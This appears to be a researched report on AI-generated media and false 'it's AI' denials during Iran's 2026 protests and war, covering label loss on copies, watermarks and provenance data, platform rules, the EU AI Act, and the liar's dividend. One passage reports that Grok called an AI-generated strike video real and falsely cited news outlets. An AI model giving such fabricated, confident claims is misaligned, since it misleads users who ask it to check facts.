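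Iran International's *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026) reports that the research group Golden Owl counted far more accounts, over 7,500 on X, in what it called a state-aligned network. Much of the difference may come from definitions. FDD's one-minute test misses accounts that vary their wording or timing, while a looser test can include people who genuinely support the government.

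Some pro-government messages may have come from hired accounts outside Iran. On 24 January, more than 200 accounts posted the same comment under a Tagesschau post, hoping that every demonstrator would be "harshly punished". Over 190 of the comments appeared within one minute. Eurovision News Spotlight reports that the accounts resembled those of commercial engagement sellers and showed signs of being in India. It could not determine who, if anyone, had paid for the comments.

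Iranian operatives used AI for propaganda later in the year. Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found they used ChatGPT to invent journalists and push anti-American stories. That operation is evidence that they were willing to deceive people with AI, but it mainly produced text.

If the accounts FDD found were typical, the blackout silenced many of the government's online supporters as well as its opponents. That makes it even more likely that the pro-government rally videos of that week came mainly from abroad. The Hindi and Arabic captions on the video DW examined are consistent with a foreign origin, although a caption is better evidence of the intended audience than of where the poster lived.

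## How the AI labels were lost, and what the rules require

The most-viewed AI-generated clip known from the protests shows the night march lit by phones. Its maker included a statement that she had used AI, but many people who copied the clip left it out. No source lists the clip among the seven NewsGuard counted, but more is known about how it spread on social media than about how any of those seven did.

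### The phone-light video

Rumor Scanner, a Bangladeshi fact-checking site, identifies the maker as Elnaz Mansouri, whose Instagram account has other AI-generated work. She posted the video on 11 January under the title "All Eyes on Iran". In the caption, she called it a "digital tribute" to the protests and told readers how to find the real video she recreated with AI. "This piece is not a replacement for reality!" she wrote, according to Fact Crescendo.

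She seems to have disclosed the AI from the start, since her caption mentions that the blackout had lasted four days, which fits a text written on 11 or 12 January. But a viewer could easily miss the disclosure. "AI" is the last word of the caption's fourth sentence, and Instagram normally shows only the beginning of a long caption until the viewer taps it. This one began with the title and the line about a tribute. None of the fact-checks describes a mark in the picture itself.

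Some users passed the disclosure on. The user whose Instagram repost led Fact Crescendo to her account told readers to look in her statement for "the use of AI in a scene". But the repost opened with "Amazing courage and bravery!", which reads more like praise for a real march than for an AI-generated one.

Others dropped the AI label. The copy that DW examined, apparently on Facebook, had more than 750,000 views. Mansouri had written that the government shut off the street lighting "to hide their numbers". The copy's caption gave nearly the same explanation, "to hide the massive scale of protesters", but did not mention AI. Its writer may have worked from her caption or from one derived from it. Another Facebook user described the march as a protest by Iranian Muslims against "Muslim laws".

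Most of the counted views of Mansouri's video were of the original post, which had a disclosure in its caption. That post got 60 million views, while the unlabeled copy DW found got 750,000. DW reports that many people reposted the video without a label but doesn't add up their views, so the total for unlabeled copies could be far higher. It is also unknown how many of the original post's viewers opened the caption. More people may have missed the disclosure on the original post than saw a copy without it.

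Mansouri confirmed to AFP on 13 January that she had made the video with AI, and she had also disclosed this on X, according to Rumor Scanner's summary of AFP's fact-check. During the 2026 war, Facebook users still presented her tribute to anti-government protesters as a video of Iranians gathering at a power plant to protect it from a US-Israeli attack. The scene is dark and shows no visible faces, so little in it contradicted the new caption.

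### The notice on the "Trump St" clip

The National reported that the AI notice on the TikTok video of a "Trump Street" sign was "in small lettering". If this was the clip that Chopra described, it also had a caption over the picture that presented the renaming as real, so the false claim was much more prominent than the AI notice.

Whether copies kept the notice depends on where it was. If someone had written it into the picture, a downloaded copy would still have it. If TikTok displayed it as a tag with the post, a copy uploaded to X would have started without it but kept the false caption, which was part of the picture. The National's description fits either possibility. Anti-government users posted street-sign videos on both X and TikTok, but neither report mentions an AI notice on the X versions.

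### Which labels survive copying

A label can be in the picture itself, in the file that contains the picture, or in the post that displays it. When someone makes a copy, a label in the picture is the most likely to remain, followed by one in the file and then one in the post.

A visible watermark, such as a company logo, usually survives a download or screen recording unless someone crops or covers it. Viewers may still ignore it. AAP FactCheck's *Deceptive footage fuels Iran-Israel conflict narratives*, from the June 2025 war, includes a picture from Facebook with the logo of Google's AI video generator still visible in the bottom right corner.

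A hidden watermark is a pattern of small changes spread over the whole picture. In a simple version, the generator makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker according to a secret pattern. The detector multiplies the picture by the pattern and adds up the results. The mark adds up steadily over the pixels, while the picture's own light and dark areas mostly cancel out:

strength of the signal = (size of the change × √number of pixels) ÷ normal variation between pixels

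Suppose the change is 1 unit, the normal variation is 50 units and the picture has a million pixels. The signal is then 20 times what chance would typically produce. If a crop removes half the pixels, the signal is still about 14 times what chance would produce, provided the detector can line up the pattern with what remains. Compression does more damage because it alters the small changes themselves. Commercial watermarks are more elaborate, but they also rely on spreading the mark widely.

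Hidden watermarks can survive sharing. In October 2026, a picture of protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower spread widely, and fact-checkers could still find Google's SynthID watermark in it, according to Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026). That was a still image, and video is usually compressed more heavily, so the example doesn't show how often a watermark would survive in a clip.

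The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Meta. When a generator makes a file, it attaches a record of the software used. It also computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A checker can later verify the signature and recompute the hash. If the signature is valid and the new hash matches the signed one, the content is the same as when the company signed it.

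This record gives more detail than a watermark and is very hard to forge. But it is stored alongside the picture, so software can copy the picture without it. A screen recording is a new file that doesn't include the original's record. A platform that re-encodes an upload has to deliberately preserve the record or sign a new one. Some generators never attach a record.

The remaining labels are attached to the post: the user's declaration, the platform's tag, and readers' notes, such as X's Community Notes.

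| Label | Where it is | After a download and new upload | After a screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | In the picture | Usually remains | Remains if it is in the recorded area |
| Hidden watermark | In the picture | Often readable, but weaker | Sometimes readable |
| Provenance data | In the file, beside the picture | Often lost | Lost |
| User's declaration in a caption | On the post | Lost unless the new user repeats it | Lost unless the caption is in the recording |
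| Platform's tag | On the post | Lost unless the new platform detects AI or the user declares it | Same |
| Readers' note | On the post | Lost unless the platform matches the copy to the original | Same, but matching is harder |

Mansouri's disclosure was in her caption, so people who saw a reposted copy of the video would see the disclosure only if the reposter included it. A line of text across the picture would have reached many more of them, though someone who wanted to deceive could still have cropped it out.

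### The platforms' rules in January 2026

The best account of Meta's rules is *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a 10 March decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The decision describes three labels.

Meta adds the first label, "AI Info", automatically to still images when it finds standard metadata from a generator. It can't do this for video, so a video gets the label only if the user discloses the use of AI or Meta's policy staff step in. Meta requires users to disclose realistic video that they made or altered digitally, but it penalises them only after they repeatedly fail to do so and the failures reach its policy staff. It has not published the criteria.

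The other two labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are for content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about an important matter and shows reliable signs of digital creation or alteration. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them, after human review. None of the three labels automatically reduces a post's distribution, but users who try to reshare it may see a warning.

When someone downloaded Mansouri's video and posted it on Facebook without a declaration, Meta therefore had no automatic way to tag it. A fact-checker's rating could still have reduced the video's reach. Outside the United States, Meta shows fewer people a post that one of its partner organisations has rated false or altered, and it applies the rating to identical and nearly identical copies. AFP rates content for Meta and had Mansouri's confirmation by 13 January. Neither DW nor Fact Crescendo mentions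 a Meta label on any copy, and no one has published what Meta did with them.

The case the Board reviewed is better evidence of how these rules worked in practice. On 15 June 2025, during the earlier war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa with the words "Live now". The page had 161,000 followers and was run by a user in the Philippines. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Meta's misinformation software put the post in the fact-checkers' queue the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. The post drew more than 700,000 views.

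According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the company maintained in November, when the Board took up the case, that the post did not break its misinformation rules. Those rules require removal only when a falsehood is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with politics. Meta also declined to add a label because too much time had passed. The Board agreed that the post could stay up but ruled that Meta should have labelled it "High Risk AI". AFP had already debunked a nearly identical video, but Meta may not have matched the two because the Facebook version had text laid over it. Weeks later, the Board also found several other versions on Meta's platforms, all unlabelled.

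This one post can't show how often Meta misses such videos, especially since the Board chose it because something appeared to have gone wrong. But the phone-light copies would have faced the same obstacles. The people who posted them did not disclose that they were AI-generated, Meta could not tag video automatically, and fact-checkers had more posts queued than they could review.

Less is known about the other two platforms. TikTok has required users to label realistic AI-generated video since 2023. A user may have added the small notice on the "Trump St" clip to comply, or TikTok may have added it. X has had a rule since 2020 against synthetic media likely to deceive people and cause harm. Neither Chopra nor The National mentions any of the seven videos being removed, labeled by a platform or given a Community Note. X users did check some footage from Iran that week. They attached a note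 to Iranian state television's helicopter report, though the note alleged the use of a green screen, not AI.

Few independent tests have checked whether platforms show the labels they promise. The Board cites a study that used C2PA's tools to inspect images and videos from Meta's own AI software. Only some of them had provenance data and received the proper label, though the Board does not give the percentage. The result matters because Meta controlled both the generator and the platform, so it did not have to rely on another company to attach the data or on a user to preserve it.

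### X's rule of March 2026

Under X's rule of 3 March, users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI can't earn advertising revenue for 90 days after a first violation. New Kerala's *X Cracks Down on AI War Videos, Suspends Revenue for Undisclosed Content* mentions a "Made with AI" label as part of the change.

X's rule on AI labels applies only to users in its revenue programme, and only to videos of armed conflict, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) points out that accounts can still share such videos without labels.

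X's rule on armed conflict would probably not have covered any of NewsGuard's seven videos. The Basij clip comes closest, because it shows women smashing a paramilitary van. But the laws of war distinguish armed conflict from riots and isolated violence, and the attack would normally count as the latter. X doesn't have to follow that definition, and its rule was plainly meant to cover the fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran, which Engadget notes had not been formally declared a war. Even under a generous reading, though, the rule would have applied to the clip only if the user who posted it was in the revenue programme. Videos of a street sign or a peaceful rally do not show armed conflict, however the rule is read.

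The rule is also hard to enforce. X finds violations through Community Notes, metadata and other technical signals, according to The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026). Metadata is one of the first things lost when people copy a clip, so the rule is easiest to enforce against someone who uploads a file straight from a generator. Someone who reposts a screen recording is less likely to be caught unless readers notice and write a note. Losing revenue also does not deter users who post for political reasons.

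Some viewers on X asked Grok, the company's chatbot, whether unlabeled videos were real, and its answers could mislead them. When an AI-generated video of strikes on Tel Aviv spread during the war, Grok told one user that it was "a real photo" and wrongly cited Reuters, CNN and Euronews as sources.

### The Oversight Board's recommendations and Meta's reply

A week after X's announcement, the Board made seven recommendations to Meta. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations. On the day of the decision, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS said that whether it had any real impact would depend on Meta's response.

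Meta replied on 8 May, and the Board's co-chair, Khaled Mansour, summarised the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. The last column below shows how each recommendation would apply to an unlabelled Facebook copy of the phone-light video.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply | Would it have helped with the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined | Only by making the rules clearer |
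| Act on misinformation that risks imminent harm without waiting for outside partners | Already does this, according to Meta | Probably not, as the clip was unlikely to cause imminent harm |
| Show users provenance data wherever it is available | Partly implemented | Only if the copy still had the data |
| Invest in better detection of AI-generated video and audio | Partly implemented | Yes, if the tools worked on compressed copies |
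| Put provenance data and hidden watermarks in all output of Meta's AI tools | Partly implemented | Only if Mansouri had used Meta's tools |
| Apply the "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" labels much more often | Assessing whether it is feasible | Yes |
| Explain the penalties for not declaring AI | Assessing whether it is feasible | Perhaps, by deterring some users |

Meta's "High Risk AI" label covers any important public matter, while X's rule covers only war. A mass protest during a deadly crackdown clearly qualifies for Meta's label. By mid-January there was also reliable evidence that the phone-light video was AI-generated, because its maker had confirmed it to a news agency. The main obstacle was getting a copy to the few employees who could apply the label, so the recommendation to use it more often matters most here.

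Meta has committed to very little on that point. Mansour calculates that the company has implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021 in full or in part, but notes that a few have remained under "feasibility assessment" for more than two years. He speaks for the Board, so his impatience is unsurprising, but his account of the delays is specific. He is less persuasive when he treats the missing rulebook as a serious loss, because a new document would not have put a label on any of the copies. The Board wanted the rulebook so that users would not confuse routine AI labels with accusations of deception, which is a reasonable aim.

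More labels might also achieve less than the Board hopes. A "High Risk AI" label doesn't make Meta show a post to fewer people, and some Board members argued that labels are not enough in a crisis unless Meta also reduces distribution. The case for doing so is strong for copies with false captions but much weaker for Mansouri's own post, which was open about using AI. A system that matched copies by picture alone would treat both the same way.

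### The EU's duty to mark AI content

No EU-wide duty to mark AI-generated video was in force in January 2026. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, introduced one on 2 August. Companies that provide generators must mark the images, video, audio and text their generators produce so that software can recognise them as artificial. The marks must be as robust as technically feasible.

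Shortly before the August deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give companies more time for generators already on the market. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems placed on the market from 2 August had to comply at once, and older ones by 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The December date applied to Sora 2 and other generators available at the time of the protests. It has now passed, so the duty covers both older and newer systems.

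Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The European Commission published a code of practice with practical guidance in June, but companies can choose whether to sign it (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

The Act also requires some users of AI to label deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered media that could pass as authentic. This duty began on 2 August as well, but it applies only to people and organisations that use AI professionally, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It might cover an artist who makes videos for a living, but not someone who makes a clip at home for fun. Mansouri had in any case already disclosed her use of AI, which is the main thing the Act would have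 required of her.

For a clip like "Trump St" made today, the law should therefore ensure that the original file has a machine-readable mark. But this duty falls on the generator's provider, and it does not by itself make a platform read the mark or show viewers a label. Copying can still remove the mark if it is only in the metadata. The January clips do not need marking because they were in circulation before 2 August, although COBALT notes that the Commission recommends marking such content retroactively where feasible.

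The largest gap concerns people who repost videos. Someone who downloads an AI-generated video and uploads it with a false caption has not provided or used a generator, so neither duty in Article 50 appears to cover them. Reposters separated the phone-light video from its disclosure.

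## How genuine footage came to be dismissed as AI

In 2026, people often dismissed real pictures from Iran as AI-generated, while others mistook AI-generated clips for news footage.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted this in 2018 and called it the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone confronted with true evidence can gain by calling it fake. The term is slightly misleading because many people who call a real picture AI-generated believe what they say, though a government can still benefit from their mistake.

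### Why denial becomes cheaper

When fakes were rare, few people believed someone who claimed that a video of him was fabricated, and the claim could make him look like a liar as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the viewer's judgement as an inference that depends on how common fakes seem to be. In a simple version, a person shown in a fake always denies it, and a person shown in a real recording denies it with probability d. If the viewer thinks that a share f of such recordings are fake, then after a denial:

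chance that the recording is fake = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × d)

If guilty people always deny, d is 1 and the answer is f. The denial then carries no information, so the viewer's estimate depends only on what he already believed. A viewer who thinks 1% of protest videos are fake will give the denier a 1% chance of telling the truth. If he then reads about many AI clips and comes to think 30% are fake, he will raise that chance to 30%.

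A denial can also be useful without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander at the International Criminal Court who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges never accept this, the other side may have to spend time and money proving the recording is real. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) make a similar argument about public opinion. They say a false accusation only has to create "an interval of doubt", because many people will have moved on before the correction arrives.

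During the January protests, commentators abroad who defended the Iranian government dismissed videos of the crackdown as fake, old or AI-generated, according to Almasi. The accusation was credible partly because it was sometimes true. Fact-checkers found that several popular clips were old, foreign or AI-generated, so Almasi overstates the case in saying that independent checks consistently confirmed the footage.

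### The protester in front of the motorcycles

On Monday 29 December 2025, a protester sat down in the middle of Jomhouri Street in Tehran and stayed there as security forces advanced on motorcycles. The scene reminded many people of the man who faced a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Iran International's *Protester stands ground as security forces move on Tehran market unrest* (2025), published the same day, gives that date. Alimardani gives 28 December in a podcast interview, On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, but that is probably a day early. A second video showed the sit-down ending with the protester being beaten, according to Iran International's *Tehran's Tank Man* (2025).

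Masoud Piahoo, a merchant in the bazaar, had filmed the scene from his workplace above the street. His lawyer says that Piahoo posted the clip only to a private Instagram story and that someone else took it from there and published it, according to HRANA's *Supreme Court Upholds 10-Year Prison Sentence for Masoud Payahu*.

According to Alimardani, the video was low quality because it was zoomed in from a tall building. Someone took a screenshot, and the same person or someone else ran it through a generative AI editing tool, which merged two of the officers into one. Israel's official Persian-language account shared the edited image, and people then claimed that the whole scene was an Israeli conspiracy.

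The merged officers are a typical result of AI enhancement. If software enlarges a frame fourfold in each direction, the new picture has 16 pixels for every original one, and the software estimates the extra detail from what similar pictures usually look like. Two dark figures that overlap in a blur can easily come out as one sharp figure. The enhanced frame looks better than the original at a glance, but a closer look shows errors such as the wrong number of legs.

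The Israeli post is the least certain part of this history. Misbar and Al Bawaba covered an altered picture from an Israeli account, but it was apparently the one of the water cannon in Hamadan, and neither outlet mentions the seated protester. The account may have shared both pictures, or Alimardani may have conflated the two cases. The Hamadan picture certainly prompted the same accusation. Al Bawaba reported that critics said the officers' uniforms bore Hebrew insignia, whereas Misbar found only gibberish. If both were looking at the same lettering, some viewers mistook a software error for a sign of Israeli involvement.

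By 20 January the Hamadan picture was part of a longer argument in *Fake deaths and celebs* (Qarehgozlou, 2026), an article that defends the government and calls the protests foreign-backed riots. The article lists the picture among a series of fakes and describes it as an AI-generated video. It also lists a post about a woman named Negin Ghadimi, said to have been shot dead, that carried a photograph of a Turkish actress, and it cites research by Fittarelli and colleagues on the PRISONBREAK network. Some of these examples are sound, but they can't support the article's conclusion. A wrong photograph doesn't show whether a woman of that name died, and the article leaves out the real video from Hamadan.

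Israeli officials had made the conspiracy theory easier to believe. On the day of the sit-down, a Persian account widely thought to be linked to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told protesters "We are with you in the field as well", according to Middle East Eye's *Strange figures and unexplained killings*. Israel's heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, also said that "our people" were working in Iran. These statements may be evidence that Israel had agents in the country or wanted to seem powerful there, but they are not evidence that anyone staged the sit-down.

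The strongest evidence against the theory that Israel made up the scene is that Iran prosecuted Piahoo for filming it, which makes sense only if the event took place. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the Tehran Revolutionary Court sentenced him to ten years in prison under a law on espionage and cooperation with Israel, and that the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. In a video released on 1 June, the day before he was due in prison, Piahoo said he had never denied filming the scene but had nothing to do with its spread (RFE/RL, *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment*).

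His case also shows the limits of one popular remedy, having cameras attach signed provenance data to everything they record. Suppose 900 real recordings and 100 fake ones are in circulation. If none are signed, each has a 10% chance of being fake. If photographers sign 600 of the real ones, 100 of the remaining 400 are fake, so an unsigned recording now has a 25% chance of being fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a penalty for not signing. News agencies can avoid it fairly easily, but a witness in Tehran may not be able to, because data that proves where and when a video was made can also help the police find the person who made it. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt this data and control who sees it, but a guard at a checkpoint can still demand the phone.

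### Real events with invented details

AI-enhanced pictures of real events became common during the war. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, examined a sharp photograph of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The event was real. A video of the same scene had circulated since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and AFP found an earlier, blurry copy of the photograph on Telegram that matched except for the level of detail. But the sharp version had been enhanced with AI and contained Google's SynthID watermark, and the pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand, so a checker could reasonably have called it a fake.

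Enhancement can also change what a picture seems to prove. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq, users shared an enhanced image with far larger fire and smoke than the original. In January, a blurred frame from a real video showed Alex Pretti falling to his knees as US immigration agents shot him in Minneapolis. He was holding a phone, but some users thought they saw a weapon in the AI-enhanced version.

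Nobody has shown that the person who sharpened the Tehran screenshot meant any harm, but others have deliberately made real pictures look fake. Alimardani and Rigot report that in April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and that users then shared it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

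### The dubbed chants

On 30 December, an X account posted a protest video in which chants for Reza Pahlavi seemed to have been dubbed over the original sound. The account claimed to belong to the Mojahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled opposition group. It showed the video alongside the same footage without the chants and accused monarchists of fakery. Pro-government accounts quickly spread the accusation.

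Alimardani looked for earlier copies of the dubbed version and found that this account was the first to post it. She concluded that its operators "created the manipulation, and they created the accusation". She believed they were working for the Iranian government and posing as the MEK to make viewers doubt the many real recordings of people chanting for Pahlavi.

If the account really was the first to post the dubbed version, its operators probably made it, though an earlier copy could have been deleted or sent privately. Being first is weak evidence of who they were. Alimardani points out that pro-government operators have posed as diaspora groups before. But the MEK and the monarchists are old rivals, so a real MEK supporter would also have had a motive to make Pahlavi's following look fake. Pro-government accounts would have welcomed the video whoever made it.

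An opinion article in International Policy Digest gives a rival account of the dubbing, arguing that Pahlavi's supporters added chants to protest footage. It refers to forensic analyses that found studio-like sound, unnatural echoes and lips that did not match the words. Those would be good signs of dubbing in a clear recording, but lips are hard to read in a compressed night video, and chants echo oddly between tall buildings. The article describes a general pattern and does not establish who dubbed the clip of 30 December.

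Both accounts could be partly right. Monarchists may have dubbed some videos, and their opponents may have dubbed others to discredit them. Even so, not all the chants were fake. The BBC verified several recordings of them, and The Atlantic's *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* describes videos of some crowds calling for Pahlavi and others only opposing the government. The surest way to check a clip would be to compare it with a second recording of the same crowd, made from elsewhere in the street.

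### Minab and the photographs of March

After the war began, opponents of the Iranian government made the accusation too. On 28 February US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, some opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic.

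The suspicion was wrong but had a basis. Full Fact found that another picture, supposedly of the children's burial, was made with AI, and Iran's embassy in Austria had published its AI-generated schoolbag picture. Alimardani told PolitiFact that the government had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", and that people who denied the bombing were now using those fakes to support their denial.

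Some accusers also produced what looked like scientific proof. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases. In the first, a self-described visual effects artist concluded that Erfan Kouchari's photographs of victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March were very likely all AI-generated. The artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. A real forensic heatmap marks the parts of an image that look irregular. Two specialists who reviewed the artist's heatmaps found that they did not work like real ones, and one of the specialists, İlke Demir, thought that the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated.

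Kouchari posted his original files next to the edited versions he had published. The people were in identical positions in both, but his heavy editing may have made the published pictures look artificial. He wrote that he did not expect the originals to convince his accusers, and later deleted the post. Better evidence than his word came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same place seconds later from another position.

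Both men's pictures reached foreign newsrooms through the agency ABACA, which had also distributed the picture of an armed man with mismatched shoes that DW judged to be AI-generated in January. By March, an agency's name was therefore weak evidence of authenticity, and Vakili's second angle was much stronger evidence.

The other case was a New York Times photograph of 9 March, which showed a crowd in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be the new supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed in a thread with more than 600,000 views that the photograph was fabricated. Its main evidence was error level analysis, which involves saving a JPEG image again at a known quality and measuring how much each part changes. A part pasted in from another file may change by a different amount because it was compressed differently before.

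The account had tested a screenshot of an Instagram post that included the app's buttons. Saving a screenshot recompresses the whole image, which removes most traces of the photograph's history and makes sharp edges and lettering stand out whether or not anyone has altered the picture. The account also posted a "normal map", a 3D graphics tool that turns any flat photograph into coloured patterns and can't detect AI. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression, and Tuquero also reported that the picture was authentic and taken by a photojournalist.

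anlen and Alimardani call this a coordinated effort and say that many Iranians abroad had already accepted the accusation by the time of the reply. They document one thread and its copies on other platforms, which is less than coordination, and they did not survey anyone. The error in the analysis is beyond dispute, though, and few of the people who saw the thread would have known how to find it.

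Viewers also dismissed genuine footage from outside Iran as AI, including a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu (Βλαχάκης, 2026, *«Είναι AI»*).

### The eight women

The false claim that came with Trump's collage of eight Iranian women probably mattered more than the AI, although the case is often described as another example of AI casting doubt on real people. On 21 April, hours before US and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Islamabad, Trump shared a post saying that Iran was about to hang all eight. Iran's judiciary called this "fake news" the same day. It said some of the women were free and the rest would face prison at most.

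The reply was partly true. Alimardani found a documented case for each woman. Two were out on bail, two had been detained, with no news of them since, and two were girls of about 15 or 16. Mahboubeh Shabani, who had carried wounded protesters on her motorcycle, faced a charge that can bring the death penalty but had no verdict. Only Bita Hemmati had a confirmed death sentence.

Her case alone shows that the judiciary was lying or badly informed about its own courts. A revolutionary court had sentenced her days earlier. State media had broadcast her forced confession on 15 January, made in front of the head of the judiciary, according to Iran Human Rights' *Four January Protesters Including Woman Sentenced to Death*.

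The part of the judiciary's statement that Alimardani quotes does not mention AI. It disputes the claim about executions, which Trump's side had exaggerated without using AI. The next day Trump announced that Iran had cancelled the hangings at his request, and that four women would go free and four would serve a month in prison. Alimardani could not trace these figures to any court, reporter or rights group. Iran's embassy in South Africa took the idea for its mock collage from the retouched faces and thanked ChatGPT in the caption, but the judiciary could have given the same reply if the photographs had not been retouched.

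In a clearer example from earlier in the year, Iran International, one of the government's best-known critics, shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed guards moving political prisoners to a Revolutionary Guards base to serve as human shields. The judiciary correctly identified the video as a fabrication. Then, as Chesney and Citron had predicted, it used the fake to dismiss reports about the treatment of prisoners in general as enemy propaganda. The broadcaster quietly removed the video.

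Alimardani is an author of, or the main voice in, most accounts of these cases, and her employer, WITNESS, campaigns for better ways to authenticate video. Several of the facts have other support, including the Piahoo verdict and the New York Times photograph. There is much less other support for her judgements about how much harm the accusations did.

### Experiments on false denial

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether false denial works, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician through text or video, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician claimed the story was fake. One kind of response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other tried to rally supporters against the politician's opponents.

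Denials worked when the scandal was reported in text. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that in one of the studies, 44% of the people who had only read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Denial also helped the politician more than an apology or silence, according to Williamson in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. It worked even on voters of the opposing party, so it does more than give loyal supporters an excuse to keep supporting the politician.

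For video, the researchers found no effect in most cases. This fits poorly with the usual account of the liar's dividend, which is mainly about deepfakes, but the finding may be out of date. The study appeared in February 2024, when most people had seen few convincing AI videos, and by the reasoning above, a denial becomes more persuasive as viewers come to think that fakes are common. The same participants might trust a video less after the spring of 2026.

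The difference between text and video also matters for Iran, because written reports could get out during the blackout when recordings could not. If the American results carry over, those reports were the easiest evidence to deny. The results may well not carry over, because a massacre is very different from a politician's scandal and Iranian officials are not seeking American votes.

Experiments on warnings had somewhat different results. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone admitting to a crime or a moral offence. A warning that this video was fake made viewers more likely to think so, but the confession still influenced many who believed the warning. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to call the video fake, but it did make them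 less sure that the person was guilty.

This second result looks like a small liar's dividend for video, which Schiff and colleagues mostly did not find. The studies may not conflict, because this one tested how a neutral warning affected belief in someone's guilt, while Schiff and colleagues tested how a politician's own denial affected support for him or her. But the general warning reduced the video's influence without helping anyone recognise it as fake, and there is no obvious reason why such vague doubt wouldn't also reduce the influence of a real video. The warning experiments can't confirm this, because every video in them was fake and less trust was the right response.

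*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a second way of discrediting a video, by attacking the witness. In an experiment with roughly 1,000 people, a warning made a deepfake seem more fake and less reliable. Describing the witness as untrustworthy also made the video seem less reliable, but had no measurable effect on whether people thought it was fake. The warning had a larger effect when the witness seemed credible, perhaps because there was more trust to lose. This video was fake too. If the result holds for real ones, someone could discredit footage from Tehran by calling the person who sent it an Israeli agent, without claiming that the footage is fake.

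In another experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check eliminated what the politician had gained by lying. But the researchers showed participants the fact-check, whereas many people who saw the thread about the New York Times photograph probably never saw the newspaper's reply.

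## What the view counts show about influence

NewsGuard's count of 3.5 million views is the only published measure of the seven videos' audience. It doesn't measure influence, because platforms add a view when a post appears on a screen or a clip starts to play, regardless of what the viewer thinks of it.

### How X, TikTok and Instagram count a view

X adds a view when a logged-in user sees a post in the main feed, in search results or on a profile, even if the user doesn't play the video. According to X's *About view counts*, someone who sees a post on both a computer and a phone counts twice, and authors who look at their own posts count too. X leaves out views of posts embedded on other websites, so a post that news sites embed has a larger audience than its counter shows.

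X also keeps a separate view count for each video, which combines all posts containing that video, according to X's developer documentation. An analyst who added up the video counts of five posts with the same clip would therefore count the whole audience five times. AFP attributes the nearly 720,000 views of the Basij clip to one post, which suggests that the figure is a post count, but neither AFP nor The National says which kind of count NewsGuard added up.

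TikTok counts a view when a video starts to play, according to Emplifi's *Video views (ADS)*, a guide to advertising metrics. Winnin's *What is considered a "view" for each platform?* gives the same rule for ordinary posts. Videos in TikTok's main feed start automatically, so a person who immediately swipes past one still adds a view.

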